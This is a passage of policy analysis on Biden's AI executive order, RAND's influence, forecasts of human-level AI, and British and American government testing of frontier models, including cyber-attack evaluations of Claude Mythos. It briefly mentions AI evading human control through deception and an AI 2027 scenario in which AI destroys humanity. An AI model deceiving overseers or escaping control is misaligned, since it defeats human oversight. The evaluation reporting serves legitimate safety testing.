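Reed, a political adviser rather than a technologist, led the effort. He told the Associated Press that Biden had seen AI-made pictures of himself and his dog, heard a cloned voice, and watched a new *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI. Prabhakar, an engineer, had run both the Pentagon's research agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body that writes technical standards. Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, was an academic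 from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank on technology and national security.

Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, had hired Buchanan while he was himself working in the White House, according to documents obtained for the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Matheny used a law that lets agencies borrow university staff. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan, and the government reimbursed the university. Between 2019 and 2021, CSET received $97 million, almost its whole budget, from Open Philanthropy, the effective altruist funder whose links to Britain's taskforce had drawn complaints. The foundation's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was also a major early investor in Anthropic. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and answered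 only to Biden and senior staff. The *Examiner* acknowledges that donors often back people who already agree with them.

On 21 July Biden announced the first result, eight voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to let insiders and outsiders test new models before release, including for whether the models could help with biological weapons or cyber-attacks, and to share what they learned about risks with one another and governments. They would guard the weights of unreleased models (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves), reward outsiders who found flaws, and develop ways of marking AI-made sound and images. They would also publish their models' abilities and limits, research risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer. Most of these promises covered only models more powerful than those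 already on sale.

The White House published the commitments without naming an author. Its staff had negotiated them with the companies for weeks, and because they were voluntary, no company had to accept a sentence it disliked. The leading laboratories already did much of what they promised, or had said they would. The commitments included no deadlines or penalties, but they did put the companies on record. One of the subjects they covered was the results of safety tests, which companies soon had to report.

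### Ten to the power of 26

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. It is very long, and most of it concerns workers, civil rights, privacy, competition and the government's own use of AI, much as one would expect from the Blueprint and the June guest list. Section 4, on safety and security, was newer. Biden gave the commerce secretary 90 days to require companies to report on "dual-use foundation models", including their training plans, their security measures, who held the weights, and the results of red-teaming, or deliberately attacking a model to find its flaws (Federal Register 2023). Until NIST wrote guidelines for such tests, companies had to report whatever they had found about biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real events and self-replication.

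Biden had no new law to rely on, so he used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives presidents power over industry for national defence, to obtain AI companies' test results. The companies would run those tests themselves, an arrangement that Ian Hogarth had called "marking their own homework". A new US AI Safety Institute would do the government's own testing, but it needed the companies' agreement.

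The order defines a dual-use foundation model as a broadly trained model, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that performs well at seriously dangerous tasks or could easily be modified to do so. The order's examples are helping non-experts to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyber-attacks, and evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". The last is the open letters' worry about loss of control, stated in fairly sober language. According to public accounts, it had hardly come up in either of Biden's meetings.

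Nobody can know whether a model meets this definition until it has been trained and tested, so the interim rule used the amount of computation instead. A company had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single additions or multiplications, for example). The order also covered computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second, which would take about twelve days to reach the model threshold at full theoretical speed. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, manages roughly 10^15 operations a second, so reaching the threshold in three months would take about 13,000 of them at full speed, and considerably more in practice. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at around 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold.

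Computation has advantages as a trigger for oversight. A company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, while there is still time to act. The chips are expensive and hard to hide, only a few firms can afford the number required, and more computation has generally produced more capable models. In a statement to a Senate subcommittee, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) argued that oversight has to begin with large concentrations of hardware, because once a developer has posted a full model online, its spread "essentially cannot be stopped".

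But the number of operations used to train a model is only an indirect measure of how dangerous it is. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same computation, so a model as capable as the first to cross 10^26 operations may soon need far fewer and fall below the threshold. A small model trained on hazardous data can also be more dangerous than a large one trained on general data. The drafters evidently accepted this, since they set the threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences a thousand times lower, at 10^23.

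No one published a calculation showing that danger begins at 10^26. Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, described the number only as "several times larger than any AI system made before". A threshold chosen that way would be a poor basis for a ban, but it seems defensible when crossing it means sending the government a report, and the order told the commerce secretary to keep the criteria up to date.

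### What RAND contributed

*Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023), testimony given to a House committee on 22 June, four months before the order, proposed that companies report training runs above 10^26 operations, the threshold the order later used. It also proposed reporting for clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips and models with more than 100 billion parameters. Matheny had by then left the White House to run RAND. Alstott had also worked at the White House, on the National Security Council and in the science office. RAND's outside advice therefore came from people who had recently worked in the offices they were advising.

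The extent of RAND's role in drafting the order is disputed. Politico reported that Alstott and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, mainly for section 4. Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, drew on that reporting when he set out the allegations in a 2024 letter to Matheny. Days before Biden signed the order, Matheny had acknowledged some help with drafting. A RAND spokesperson described that help as initial recommendations for some provisions.

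Cruz's letter is highly partisan and treats the order as a scheme to censor speech. He also wrongly claims that Biden adopted all six of the recommendations Alstott had made to the Senate. Alstott wanted independent assessors to review frontier models and the government to be able to hold back any that failed, as it can with rocket launches. Section 4 of the order has nothing like that. Alstott also wanted compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, while Biden made screening a condition of federal research funding. RAND demonstrably got the reporting threshold and softer versions of several other ideas.

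The evidence behind RAND's advice was mixed. Alstott told the senators that existing models could already help terrorists conceive, design and carry out biological attacks that would cause pandemics, but his statement included no data. Four months later RAND published an experiment in which teams planned such attacks with and without a language model, and it found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. The White House had acted before that test, on the judgment of people it knew and trusted. RAND deserves some credit for publishing a result that weakened its own argument, which goes some way towards passing Haas's test.

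Cruz's other charge was that the order served the big AI companies. Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on AI and related risks, and Matheny had been one of five trustees with a say in choosing Anthropic's board until he stepped down in December 2023, though Cruz wrote as if he still were. These were real conflicts of interest, and the White House could have avoided them by asking someone else to check RAND's drafts. However, the rule itself fits the charge poorly, because a threshold that no existing model had reached would apply first to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and similar companies, and spare smaller competitors altogether. The airlines Stigler described asked the state for much more useful help. On the other hand, the burden was light, and Matheny had told Congress that many AI firms wanted oversight because "It's good for business".

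### Two advisory bodies

Biden's government also had formal channels for advice, including the National AI Advisory Committee, which Congress had created before he took office to advise the president and the office that coordinates federal AI research. The commerce secretary appointed its first 27 members in 2022, from companies, universities, non-profits and trade unions. Miriam Vogel, who ran a non-profit concerned with bias in AI, was chair, and James Manyika of Google was her deputy. The committee held public meetings and published its advice. In its first annual report, in May 2023, it recommended support for NIST's work on AI risk and better-staffed AI posts in the White House. Both ideas were close to what officials were already doing, so the committee's influence is hard to trace.

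The Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board got much more attention. Biden ordered the Department of Homeland Security to set it up to advise on AI in critical infrastructure such as power, transport and finance. When the homeland security secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, announced its 22 members in April 2024, thirteen ran companies. They included Altman, Amodei, Nadella and Pichai, who were all the guests at the 4 May 2023 meeting, as well as Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and the heads of Delta Air Lines and Occidental Petroleum. SecurityWeek's *Tech CEOs Altman, Nadella, Pichai and Others Join Government AI Safety Board* reported that "corporate executives dominate" the board.

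The Stack quoted Timnit Gebru's comment, "Foxes guarding the hen house". Its article noted that neither she nor Margaret Mitchell, another critic who had worked at Google, had a seat, and doubted that companies with billions invested in AI would recommend serious limits on its use. ITPro's *Concerns raised over lack of open source representation* reported a separate complaint that the department had left out developers of openly available models.

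Mayorkas replied that he had helped choose the members and had "no hesitation" about Altman, according to FedScoop's *DHS launches safety and security board focused on AI and critical infrastructure* (2024). He had left out social media companies because he considered them a separate line of work. The board also included civil rights leaders, among them Maya Wiley, and the AI auditor Rumman Chowdhury. In this Mayorkas went beyond Biden's order, which had asked only for experts from the private sector, academia and government. After the first meeting, in May, he said that members regarded civil rights as "part and parcel of safety" (GovCIO's *DHS AI Board Sees Civil Rights as ‘Part and Parcel’*).

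None of this answers Gebru, who objected to the majority's interests rather than the absence of a minority. The better defence is that a board on infrastructure needs members who run infrastructure, though that justifies Delta's seat better than OpenAI's. In any case, the board had little power to abuse. The Record's *DHS announces AI safety board with OpenAI founder* describes a body that would meet quarterly and offer "practical" recommendations. The board's main visible product was a set of voluntary guidelines for infrastructure operators and AI developers, which the department wrote with its help and released in November 2024, after Biden's party had lost the presidential election.

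### The order's end

Donald Trump had campaigned on repealing the order and revoked it on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. The commerce department had proposed a permanent version of the reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it. Also on 20 January, the acting homeland security secretary dismissed every member of the department's advisory committees, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members* (2025). A letter from the Senate Homeland Security Committee (2025) called the dismissals "brash and shortsighted", but it had no visible effect. In March the Department of Homeland Security's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) abolished the AI board.

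Two RAND researchers warned in April 2024 that the order "could be overturned by a new president" and recommended that Congress consider legislation. Cruz quoted this passage in his letter. Biden had asked Congress for privacy laws but had acted alone on AI safety, because issuing an order was quicker than getting a law through a divided Congress.

Buchanan, Matheny and Alstott had reached the stage that Haas calls institutionalisation, but their posts were in the White House, where a new president replaces the staff. Pirate Wires' *Biden's AI Policy Team* found that most of Biden's senior AI staff had moved to universities and think tanks, and a few to industry. Britain's testing institute had survived a change of government the year before, with a narrower remit, because it had its own staff and a product the next prime minister wanted. The National AI Advisory Committee also kept its legal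 basis, but no law can require a president to read its advice.

Trump's team then collected its own advice, including more than 10,000 public comments (House Science Committee, 2026) for the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which focused on American dominance in AI. In June 2026, after events largely unrelated to the people Biden had consulted, Trump signed an order expanding voluntary government tests of frontier models (Ars Technica, *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem*, 2026).

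## Forecasts of human-level AI: von der Leyen's 2025 claim and its rivals

The advisers around Sunak and Biden warned that future AI models might be dangerous, but they seldom said when AI would match human abilities. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, the European Union's executive arm, gave a date on 20 May 2025 at a conference about the EU's next long-term budget. In her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025), she said that when the EU negotiated the current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", and added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year."

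The speech was mostly about regional funds, farm policy and red tape, and she brought in AI to argue for a more flexible budget. The EU commits 90 per cent of its money at the start of each budget period, and the current budget had left less than 4 per cent for surprises. She listed AI with storms and floods as something nobody could plan for years in advance. That argument doesn't depend on the new date. If the Commission's 2019 expectations were wrong by a quarter of a century, it had good reason to distrust any date, including next year.

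People who already expected powerful AI soon were pleased and a little puzzled. A comment on the LessWrong forum, under the post *President of European Commission expects human-level AI* (2025), took von der Leyen to be adjusting to what experts were telling her rather than making a prediction. The blogger Zvi, in *AI #117*, asked what she planned to do about it apart from having a flexible budget, "whatever that means". The question was fair, because a leader who really believed that machines would reason like people within a year would presumably have started with more than a budget reserve.

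### Four names and a chatbot link

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the Commission for the documents behind the sentence and got an answer about three months later. According to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), the Commission said that the estimate came from its staff's professional knowledge and scientific literature, and it named four experts: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the scientific report that governments had commissioned at Bletchley. None of the four was a sceptic, and three run companies that make more money if people expect rapid progress. Press accounts of the disclosure mention no survey, forecasting model or internal study.

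At least one of the links in the disclosure had come from ChatGPT, and the ICCL complained about transparency to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies. A Commission spokesperson replied that staff used AI daily but "there is always human oversight", according to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*. The link could mean that officials looked for support after someone asked for it, months after von der Leyen had spoken, but a speechwriter might equally have used the chatbot in May.

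The company chiefs had made less definite claims than von der Leyen did. Amodei wrote in an October 2024 essay that "powerful AI" could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, within five years. By the time of her speech, "as early as" and "within five years" had become "next year". This could happen without anyone lying, since people only had to drop the qualifications as they shortened the claim.

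### The scientists' letter

On 10 November 2025 the ICCL published an open letter in which 73 scientists from Europe, Britain and North America asked von der Leyen to withdraw the statement (summarised in MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025). Within a week more than 200 had signed. The signatories described her sources as "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology" (quoted in peberanek's *AI a velká očekávání (4)*, 2025). They also wanted the Commission to examine companies' claims properly and get impartial scientific advice, according to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract "unscientific" AI claims*.

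The signatories had a good point about procedure. The Commission enforces the EU's AI law against the same companies, and officials who repeat a vendor's forecast in a speech will find it harder to question the vendor's next one. Combs (2025), in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, notes that von der Leyen had pressed the companies for a code of conduct in 2023, so she was hardly an uncritical supporter, but even a cautious leader can get all her information from one side of a debate.

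The signatories' case had two weaknesses. They left out Bengio, who was on the Commission's own list and has won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Including him would have weakened their claim that she relied on salesmen. They also contrasted the executives' statements with "empirical evidence and formal proof", which is an odd standard for a forecast because nobody can prove when a technology will arrive. Their own view, that no data supported imminent human-level reasoning, was also a forecast, and they didn't put a number on it either.

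The Commission stood by von der Leyen. A spokesperson said it was not predicting human-level AI next year, only saying that progress was "moving faster than older forecasts suggested", and that responsible planning means "preparing for different scenarios" (RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*). The defence is partly reasonable, because her word "approach" leaves some room. But "we expect this to happen already next year" is a prediction on any ordinary reading, and the spokesperson replaced it with a much safer claim without admitting the change.

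In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025), Kris Shrishak of the ICCL and Abeba Birhane of Trinity College Dublin argue that the error goes beyond one speech. They point to the AI Continent plan, in which the Commission expects the next generation of models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". The Commission published the plan in April 2025, a month before the speech, so von der Leyen was probably repeating what her officials already believed. Shrishak and Birhane also cite the EU's aim of tripling its data centre capacity within five to seven years, at a time when data centres already used 22 per cent of Ireland's electricity. The EU could want more data centres without believing in AGI, if only to depend less on American ones, but an inflated forecast makes bad projects easier to approve.

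### The vice president reads *AI 2027*

In the same week as von der Leyen's speech, the American vice president, JD Vance, talked about a much more detailed forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). Published on 3 April, it is a month-by-month story of how AI might develop. In the story, companies automate programming, use that automation to speed up AI research, and reach superintelligence, meaning AI far better than any human, during 2027. The story has two endings. In one, the United States and China race on and the AI eventually destroys humanity. In the other, the Americans slow down in time to keep control, though a small group of officials and executives ends up with most of the power.

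Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticise the company, at the risk of losing his shares in it. In mid-May 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed him for *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025). Douthat then interviewed Vance at the American embassy in Rome. Vance had not listened to the podcast, but told him, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on."

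Most claims in the British and American cases reached leaders through an adviser's summary or in a meeting, but Vance says he read this one himself. He accepted only part of it. He worried that there might soon be no cybersecurity and that AI could disrupt communications in space, but he thought the economy would change fairly slowly, and even expected truck drivers to earn more. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause and Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI.

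Some readers saw this as a success for Kokotajlo, since a vice president had treated a pause as a serious question. Others thought the race argument had won, as usual. The policy record favours the second reading. The administration's AI Action Plan, published two months later, was about American dominance, and Vance's remark had no visible effect on it. Leaders can take a forecast seriously and still draw the opposite lesson from it, as Vance did when he saw a reason not to stop in the race that Kokotajlo and his colleagues had presented as leading to disaster.

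### What happened to the date

The year in the title *AI 2027* was the authors' single most likely year for AGI, or mode, though many people read it as a promise. Their median, the year by which they thought the chance reached one half, was later. The two differ because such forecasts have a long tail. Someone might give 2027 a 20 per cent chance, more than any other year, and still think AGI will more likely than not arrive after 2029. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by co-author Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 before publication. The team kept 2027 partly because it was still his most likely year and partly because changing the story would have been annoying.

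This damaged the credibility of AI 2027. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI hype, had already called the forecast "a work of fiction". After Kokotajlo's median slipped to 2029 during 2025, Marcus declared the forecast dead in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. By Marcus's account, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was angry at having been taken in. A note added to the AI 2027 website on 22 November 2025 correctly explained the difference between the mode and the median, but it would have been more useful to officials seven months earlier.

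The forecasts then moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the non-profit that Kokotajlo runs, moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for programming. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on the original timelines and was the most conservative contributor, had put a similar milestone in about 2032. By January 2026 the other forecasters had moved much closer to that date, but they moved away again in April.

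AI Futures Project's forecast moved from 2028 to 2029 and back to 2028, but it may still be useful to a leader because the group changed it in public, gave its reasons and graded its own predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. By the middle of the year, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the figure at 70 to 90 per cent, depending on the method. The group thought it had been right about automated coding in early 2026 and wrong about China, whose government had not merged its AI projects as the scenario described. This is roughly how Haas expected an epistemic community to behave, with members letting evidence count against them, although the group also chose the criteria for grading itself.

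The mid-2026 update also shows how much the answer depends on a few guesses. "Uplift" is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, so an uplift of 2 means they work twice as fast. In the simple version of the model, the quantity (uplift − 1) doubles at a steady rate until uplift reaches the level of an automated coder. Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and a target of 20. The wait is then

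5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months,

which from the summer of 2026 means the spring of 2028. The weak point is the first number. Anthropic's employees, surveyed in April 2026, put their own uplift at 4, which shortens the wait to 13 months. A study by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found an uplift as low as 1.04, though METR thought its figures too low because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04, the wait is 44 months. So two measurements of the same thing give dates between the autumn of 2027 and the spring of 2030, and the earlier one comes from people who work for an AI company. The authors suspected that those people overestimate. Kokotajlo's figure sits between the two and is mostly judgment.

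Until this update, some members of the group had forecast what would happen, while others had forecast what would happen if companies went as fast as was technically possible. They now all forecast the second, so a minister who reads "2028" is reading a date that assumes governments do not intervene. In July 2026 the group proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making the laboratories more open and spreading power among more companies and countries (Axios' *First look* (2026)). In 2025 it had insisted that its scenario was not a recommendation. Its forecasts may be just as good now, but readers have to take into account that it is also arguing for a policy.

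### How to score a forecast

Von der Leyen's sentence can't be marked right or wrong, because "approach human reasoning" has no agreed test and "we expect" has no number attached. Forecasting researchers avoid this problem by asking for the probability of an event that will clearly either happen or not, then applying the Brier score. The score is (p − outcome)², where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast that is certain and right scores 0, one that is certain and wrong scores 1, and a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25.

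Exaggerating worsens a forecaster's expected score under this rule. Someone who thinks an event has a 70 per cent chance but announces 95 per cent should expect a score of 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95², or about 0.27, compared with 0.21 for announcing 70 per cent. A chief executive speaking at a conference faces roughly the reverse incentive, since audiences remember the bold prediction and rarely work out the speaker's average score.

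The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, applied this method to AI in a 2022 tournament. It recruited experts in the relevant fields and superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate probability forecasts across many subjects. One question was whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, by 2025. The superforecasters gave this a 2.3 per cent chance and the experts 8.6 per cent. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard. The superforecasters therefore scored about 0.95 and the experts about 0.84, both far worse than a forecast of 50 per cent would have scored.

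One miss proves little, because a good forecaster who gives each of fifty events a 2.3 per cent chance should expect about one of them to happen. But this forecast erred in the same direction as most forecasts about AI had for several years, and the forecasters had no shares in AI companies and an excellent record on other subjects. Skill at forecasting elections and wars may carry over poorly to a technology with a steep trend and little history.

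The Institute's panels have since forecast a much broader milestone, AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports medians of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, assuming the milestone arrives this century. Von der Leyen had called an estimate of 2050 outdated a year earlier.

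The forecasts conflict less than they seem to. A milestone that covers every occupation is reached only when AI can do the hardest one, so its date is little guide to when AI could do the first ninety per cent. AI could "approach human reasoning" decades earlier. The medians also assume that the milestone will be reached this century, which makes them earlier than they would be if they allowed for it happening later or never.

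### December 2026

AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad two months after von der Leyen spoke, and by December 2026 it was solving famous open problems in mathematics. If reasoning means the kind of thinking mathematicians do, her forecast has held up well.

However, agents still fail many long research and work tasks. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. Scores have since risen a great deal, but the best agents still fall short on most of the projects.

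In May 2025, an enthusiast and a sceptic might each have forecast whether, by the end of 2026, AI would reach gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad and whether it would do most freelance projects as well as a professional. The first happened and the second did not. If the enthusiast had given both a 90 per cent chance and the sceptic had given both 10 per cent, each would have a Brier score of 0.01 on one question and 0.81 on the other. Their average of 0.41 is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving both a 50 per cent chance, since lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 90 per cent to the first and 10 per cent to the second would have done well, but hardly anyone was saying that to heads of government. The Commission's four experts and the 200 signatories were arguing about whether AI in general was close to people in general, which turned out to be the wrong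 question.

The record also bears on the signatories' main charge, that the executives' financial interests disqualified their forecasts. A financial interest gives someone a reason to exaggerate, and an official who hears only from such people should consult others, but it does not show that a particular forecast is wrong. The people with the most to gain were more accurate about mathematics than the disinterested panel, probably because only they could see their own unreleased models. They were too optimistic about AI's progress on ordinary work. Kokotajlo had put his OpenAI shares at risk and still gave dates much like those of his former employer, which suggests that the executives mostly believed what they were saying. It is weaker evidence that they were right, because he had learned to think about AI at the same company.

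The Commission could have asked each of its four experts for a date, a probability and a definition, and then checked how accurate their earlier predictions had been. This would have taken an official perhaps a few days, and the same method would have worked equally well for the critics.

### One future or several

Some public bodies have committed themselves more firmly than von der Leyen to a single future. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to advise it on China, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for AGI. The commissioners defined AGI as surpassing the sharpest human minds at every task, a higher bar than the one for which the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave 2050. They didn't say when they expected it, but the recommendation makes sense only if AGI is near enough to race for and the first country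 to get it keeps a lasting advantage. If either assumption is false, the government would spend a great deal of money and probably provoke China into doing the same. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, was an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the American military.

By contrast, Britain's Government Office for Science, which supports the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote five scenarios for 2030 before the Bletchley summit. They ranged from highly capable systems that behave unpredictably to one called "AI Disappoints". In 2026 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a club of mostly rich countries, set out four paths to 2030 that it considered plausible, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, also sets out where scientists disagree.

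These papers are more honest about what anyone knows, but they have faults of their own. Scenarios without probabilities can never score badly, because something on the list is bound to look right afterwards. They also let a minister pick a favourite. Someone who wants to cut the testing budget can cite the disappointing future, and someone who wants emergency powers can cite the unpredictable one, and both will have an official document on their side. (Surveys that ask experts for the chance of human extinction have the numbers but could never be marked, for the obvious reason.)

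Scenarios are most useful when officials ask which policies would be sensible in all of them, or at least easy to reverse in the ones that don't come true. A state team able to test new models meets that standard fairly easily. So does von der Leyen's more flexible budget, which would have been just as good an idea if AI progress had stopped. The plan to triple data centre capacity is harder to defend because unneeded data centres are difficult to reverse, and the Manhattan Project proposal doesn't meet the standard at all.

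## Government testing institutes in Britain and the United States

With its own tests, a government can find out what an AI model can do now without relying on a forecast. Its officials can give the model a task, watch it succeed or fail, and tell the prime minister what happened. They can also give rival companies' models the same task, and catch a company that exaggerates a danger or plays it down. Britain and the United States both announced bodies for this purpose around the time of the Bletchley summit in November 2023. Britain's, UK AISI, studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The American body, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), started with much less money and a weaker institutional position.

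### One evaluation, from access to publication

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too powerful for general release. A minister can't tell from such an announcement whether it is an honest warning, an advertisement or both. UK AISI could check because it had early access to the model, according to *That Mythos moment*, an account by the law firm Stephenson Harwood.

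Before an institute can test an unreleased model, the company has to grant access. Rob Reich, the Stanford political philosopher who had met Biden in San Francisco in 2023, worked at the American institute from April 2024 to January 2025. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, Reich (2025) describes detailed agreements with each company that set out how testers would access an unreleased model and when results would be shared.

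The testers then need tasks that resemble the danger. For cyber-attacks, UK AISI started with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to find a weakness in a system and exploit it to retrieve hidden data. These come in four grades of difficulty. Before April 2025 no model could complete an expert-grade challenge, and Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of its attempts at that grade, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. But each challenge tests one skill, and a real attack uses dozens in sequence, so the institute built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that an attacker takes over in 32 steps.

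A minister needs a comparison with human performance to make sense of a raw score. The institute estimated that people would need 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. This estimate is weaker evidence than timing a team of professionals on the same network, but it is good enough to distinguish an afternoon's work from a month's. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

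With 3 successes in 10 attempts, the usual 95 per cent interval for the model's true success rate runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. That range is too wide to rank two similar models, but a government mainly wants to know whether the model can do this at all, and one success shows that it can. The score also depends on the tester's budget. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and results were still improving at that limit, so an attacker with a larger budget would probably do better.

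Next the testers share their findings with the company, which may spot errors or repair its safeguards, and with officials, who may need details too dangerous to publish. The testers publish last, if at all. UK AISI published its Mythos results along with the limits of its tests. The simulated networks had no one defending them, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The model also failed on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which imitates an industrial control system, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial machinery. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, and that nobody could yet say how it would do against well-defended ones.

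This showed ministers that Anthropic was right to call the model a large step up. It also showed them that there was not enough evidence to infer that the model could break into a well-run bank. They could not have got this assessment from the announcement or from its critics.

Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the institute tested a newer version of the model in May. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, and did better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement by itself, since two equally good models would differ by at least that much, in either direction, about a quarter of the time. The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence because no model had completed that test before. A minister who learned in April that AI had failed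 this industrial test would have had outdated information a month later.

### Two institutes, two budgets

Sunak gave his taskforce £100 million and direct access to him, but the American institute had neither. Reich says Congress never authorised the institute or gave it money of its own, so the Commerce Department paid for it out of "couch change" left in its budget. Ian Hogarth had recruited ten researchers to the taskforce in eleven weeks, whereas Reich, who arrived five months after the American institute was announced, thinks he was about the fifth person hired. He jokes that one of his main qualifications was that he cost the government nothing. Stanford lent him under the same kind of arrangement that had brought Ben Buchanan to the White House from Georgetown. Reich, a scholar of politics, still finds it strange that outside bodies can pay for federal employees.

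No law specifically establishes either institute. UK AISI is a directorate of the technology department, so a minister could close it or change its job without asking Parliament. Its protection is that successive prime ministers have found it useful. The American institute had less of this protection, and its staff had good reason to worry when Trump took office in 2025. Reich hoped that its narrow focus would save it. It had mainly tested whether models could help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, help with cyber-attacks, or copy themselves, and Trump had as much interest in the results as Biden had.

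In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI kept the institute's voluntary agreements with AI companies and its tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. Lutnick also told it to assess foreign AI systems, especially Chinese ones, and to resist foreign rules that he considered burdensome for American companies. Resisting foreign rules is an odd task for a testing body, because it gives the people who measure a danger an official position on what governments should do about it.

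Reich was too generous in treating Britain's renaming of its institute, four months earlier, as only a change of branding, because ministers had expressly excluded bias and freedom of speech from its work. They also added a team on criminal misuse, run with the Home Office. Neither government stopped considering the risk that AI could escape human control, and research on it has since grown in Britain.

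The institutes also differ in how close they are to the secret services. Lutnick described CAISI's tests as unclassified, and the secret part of the testing has moved elsewhere. In 2026 Trump gave a testing role to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US codemaking and codebreaking agency. In *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported that a senior NSA official wanted access to every model. CAISI still handles important cases, including the repaired safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. In Britain the head of GCHQ sat on the taskforce's first advisory board, and UK AISI writes advice for companies jointly with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ.

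Neither institute is as independent of the AI companies as an auditor should be. Lutnick made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in the American government. UK AISI has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, whose models it also has to evaluate.

### Access by invitation

Reich doubts that the original bargain with companies was hard to negotiate, because a company that accepts outside tests can say it is "not grading our own homework", and may be better protected if someone sues after a disaster. He worried that the public would mistake a test for a seal of approval. He and his colleagues repeatedly said they were "not a safety certification agency", because they tested for a few specific dangers and did not assess ordinary use.

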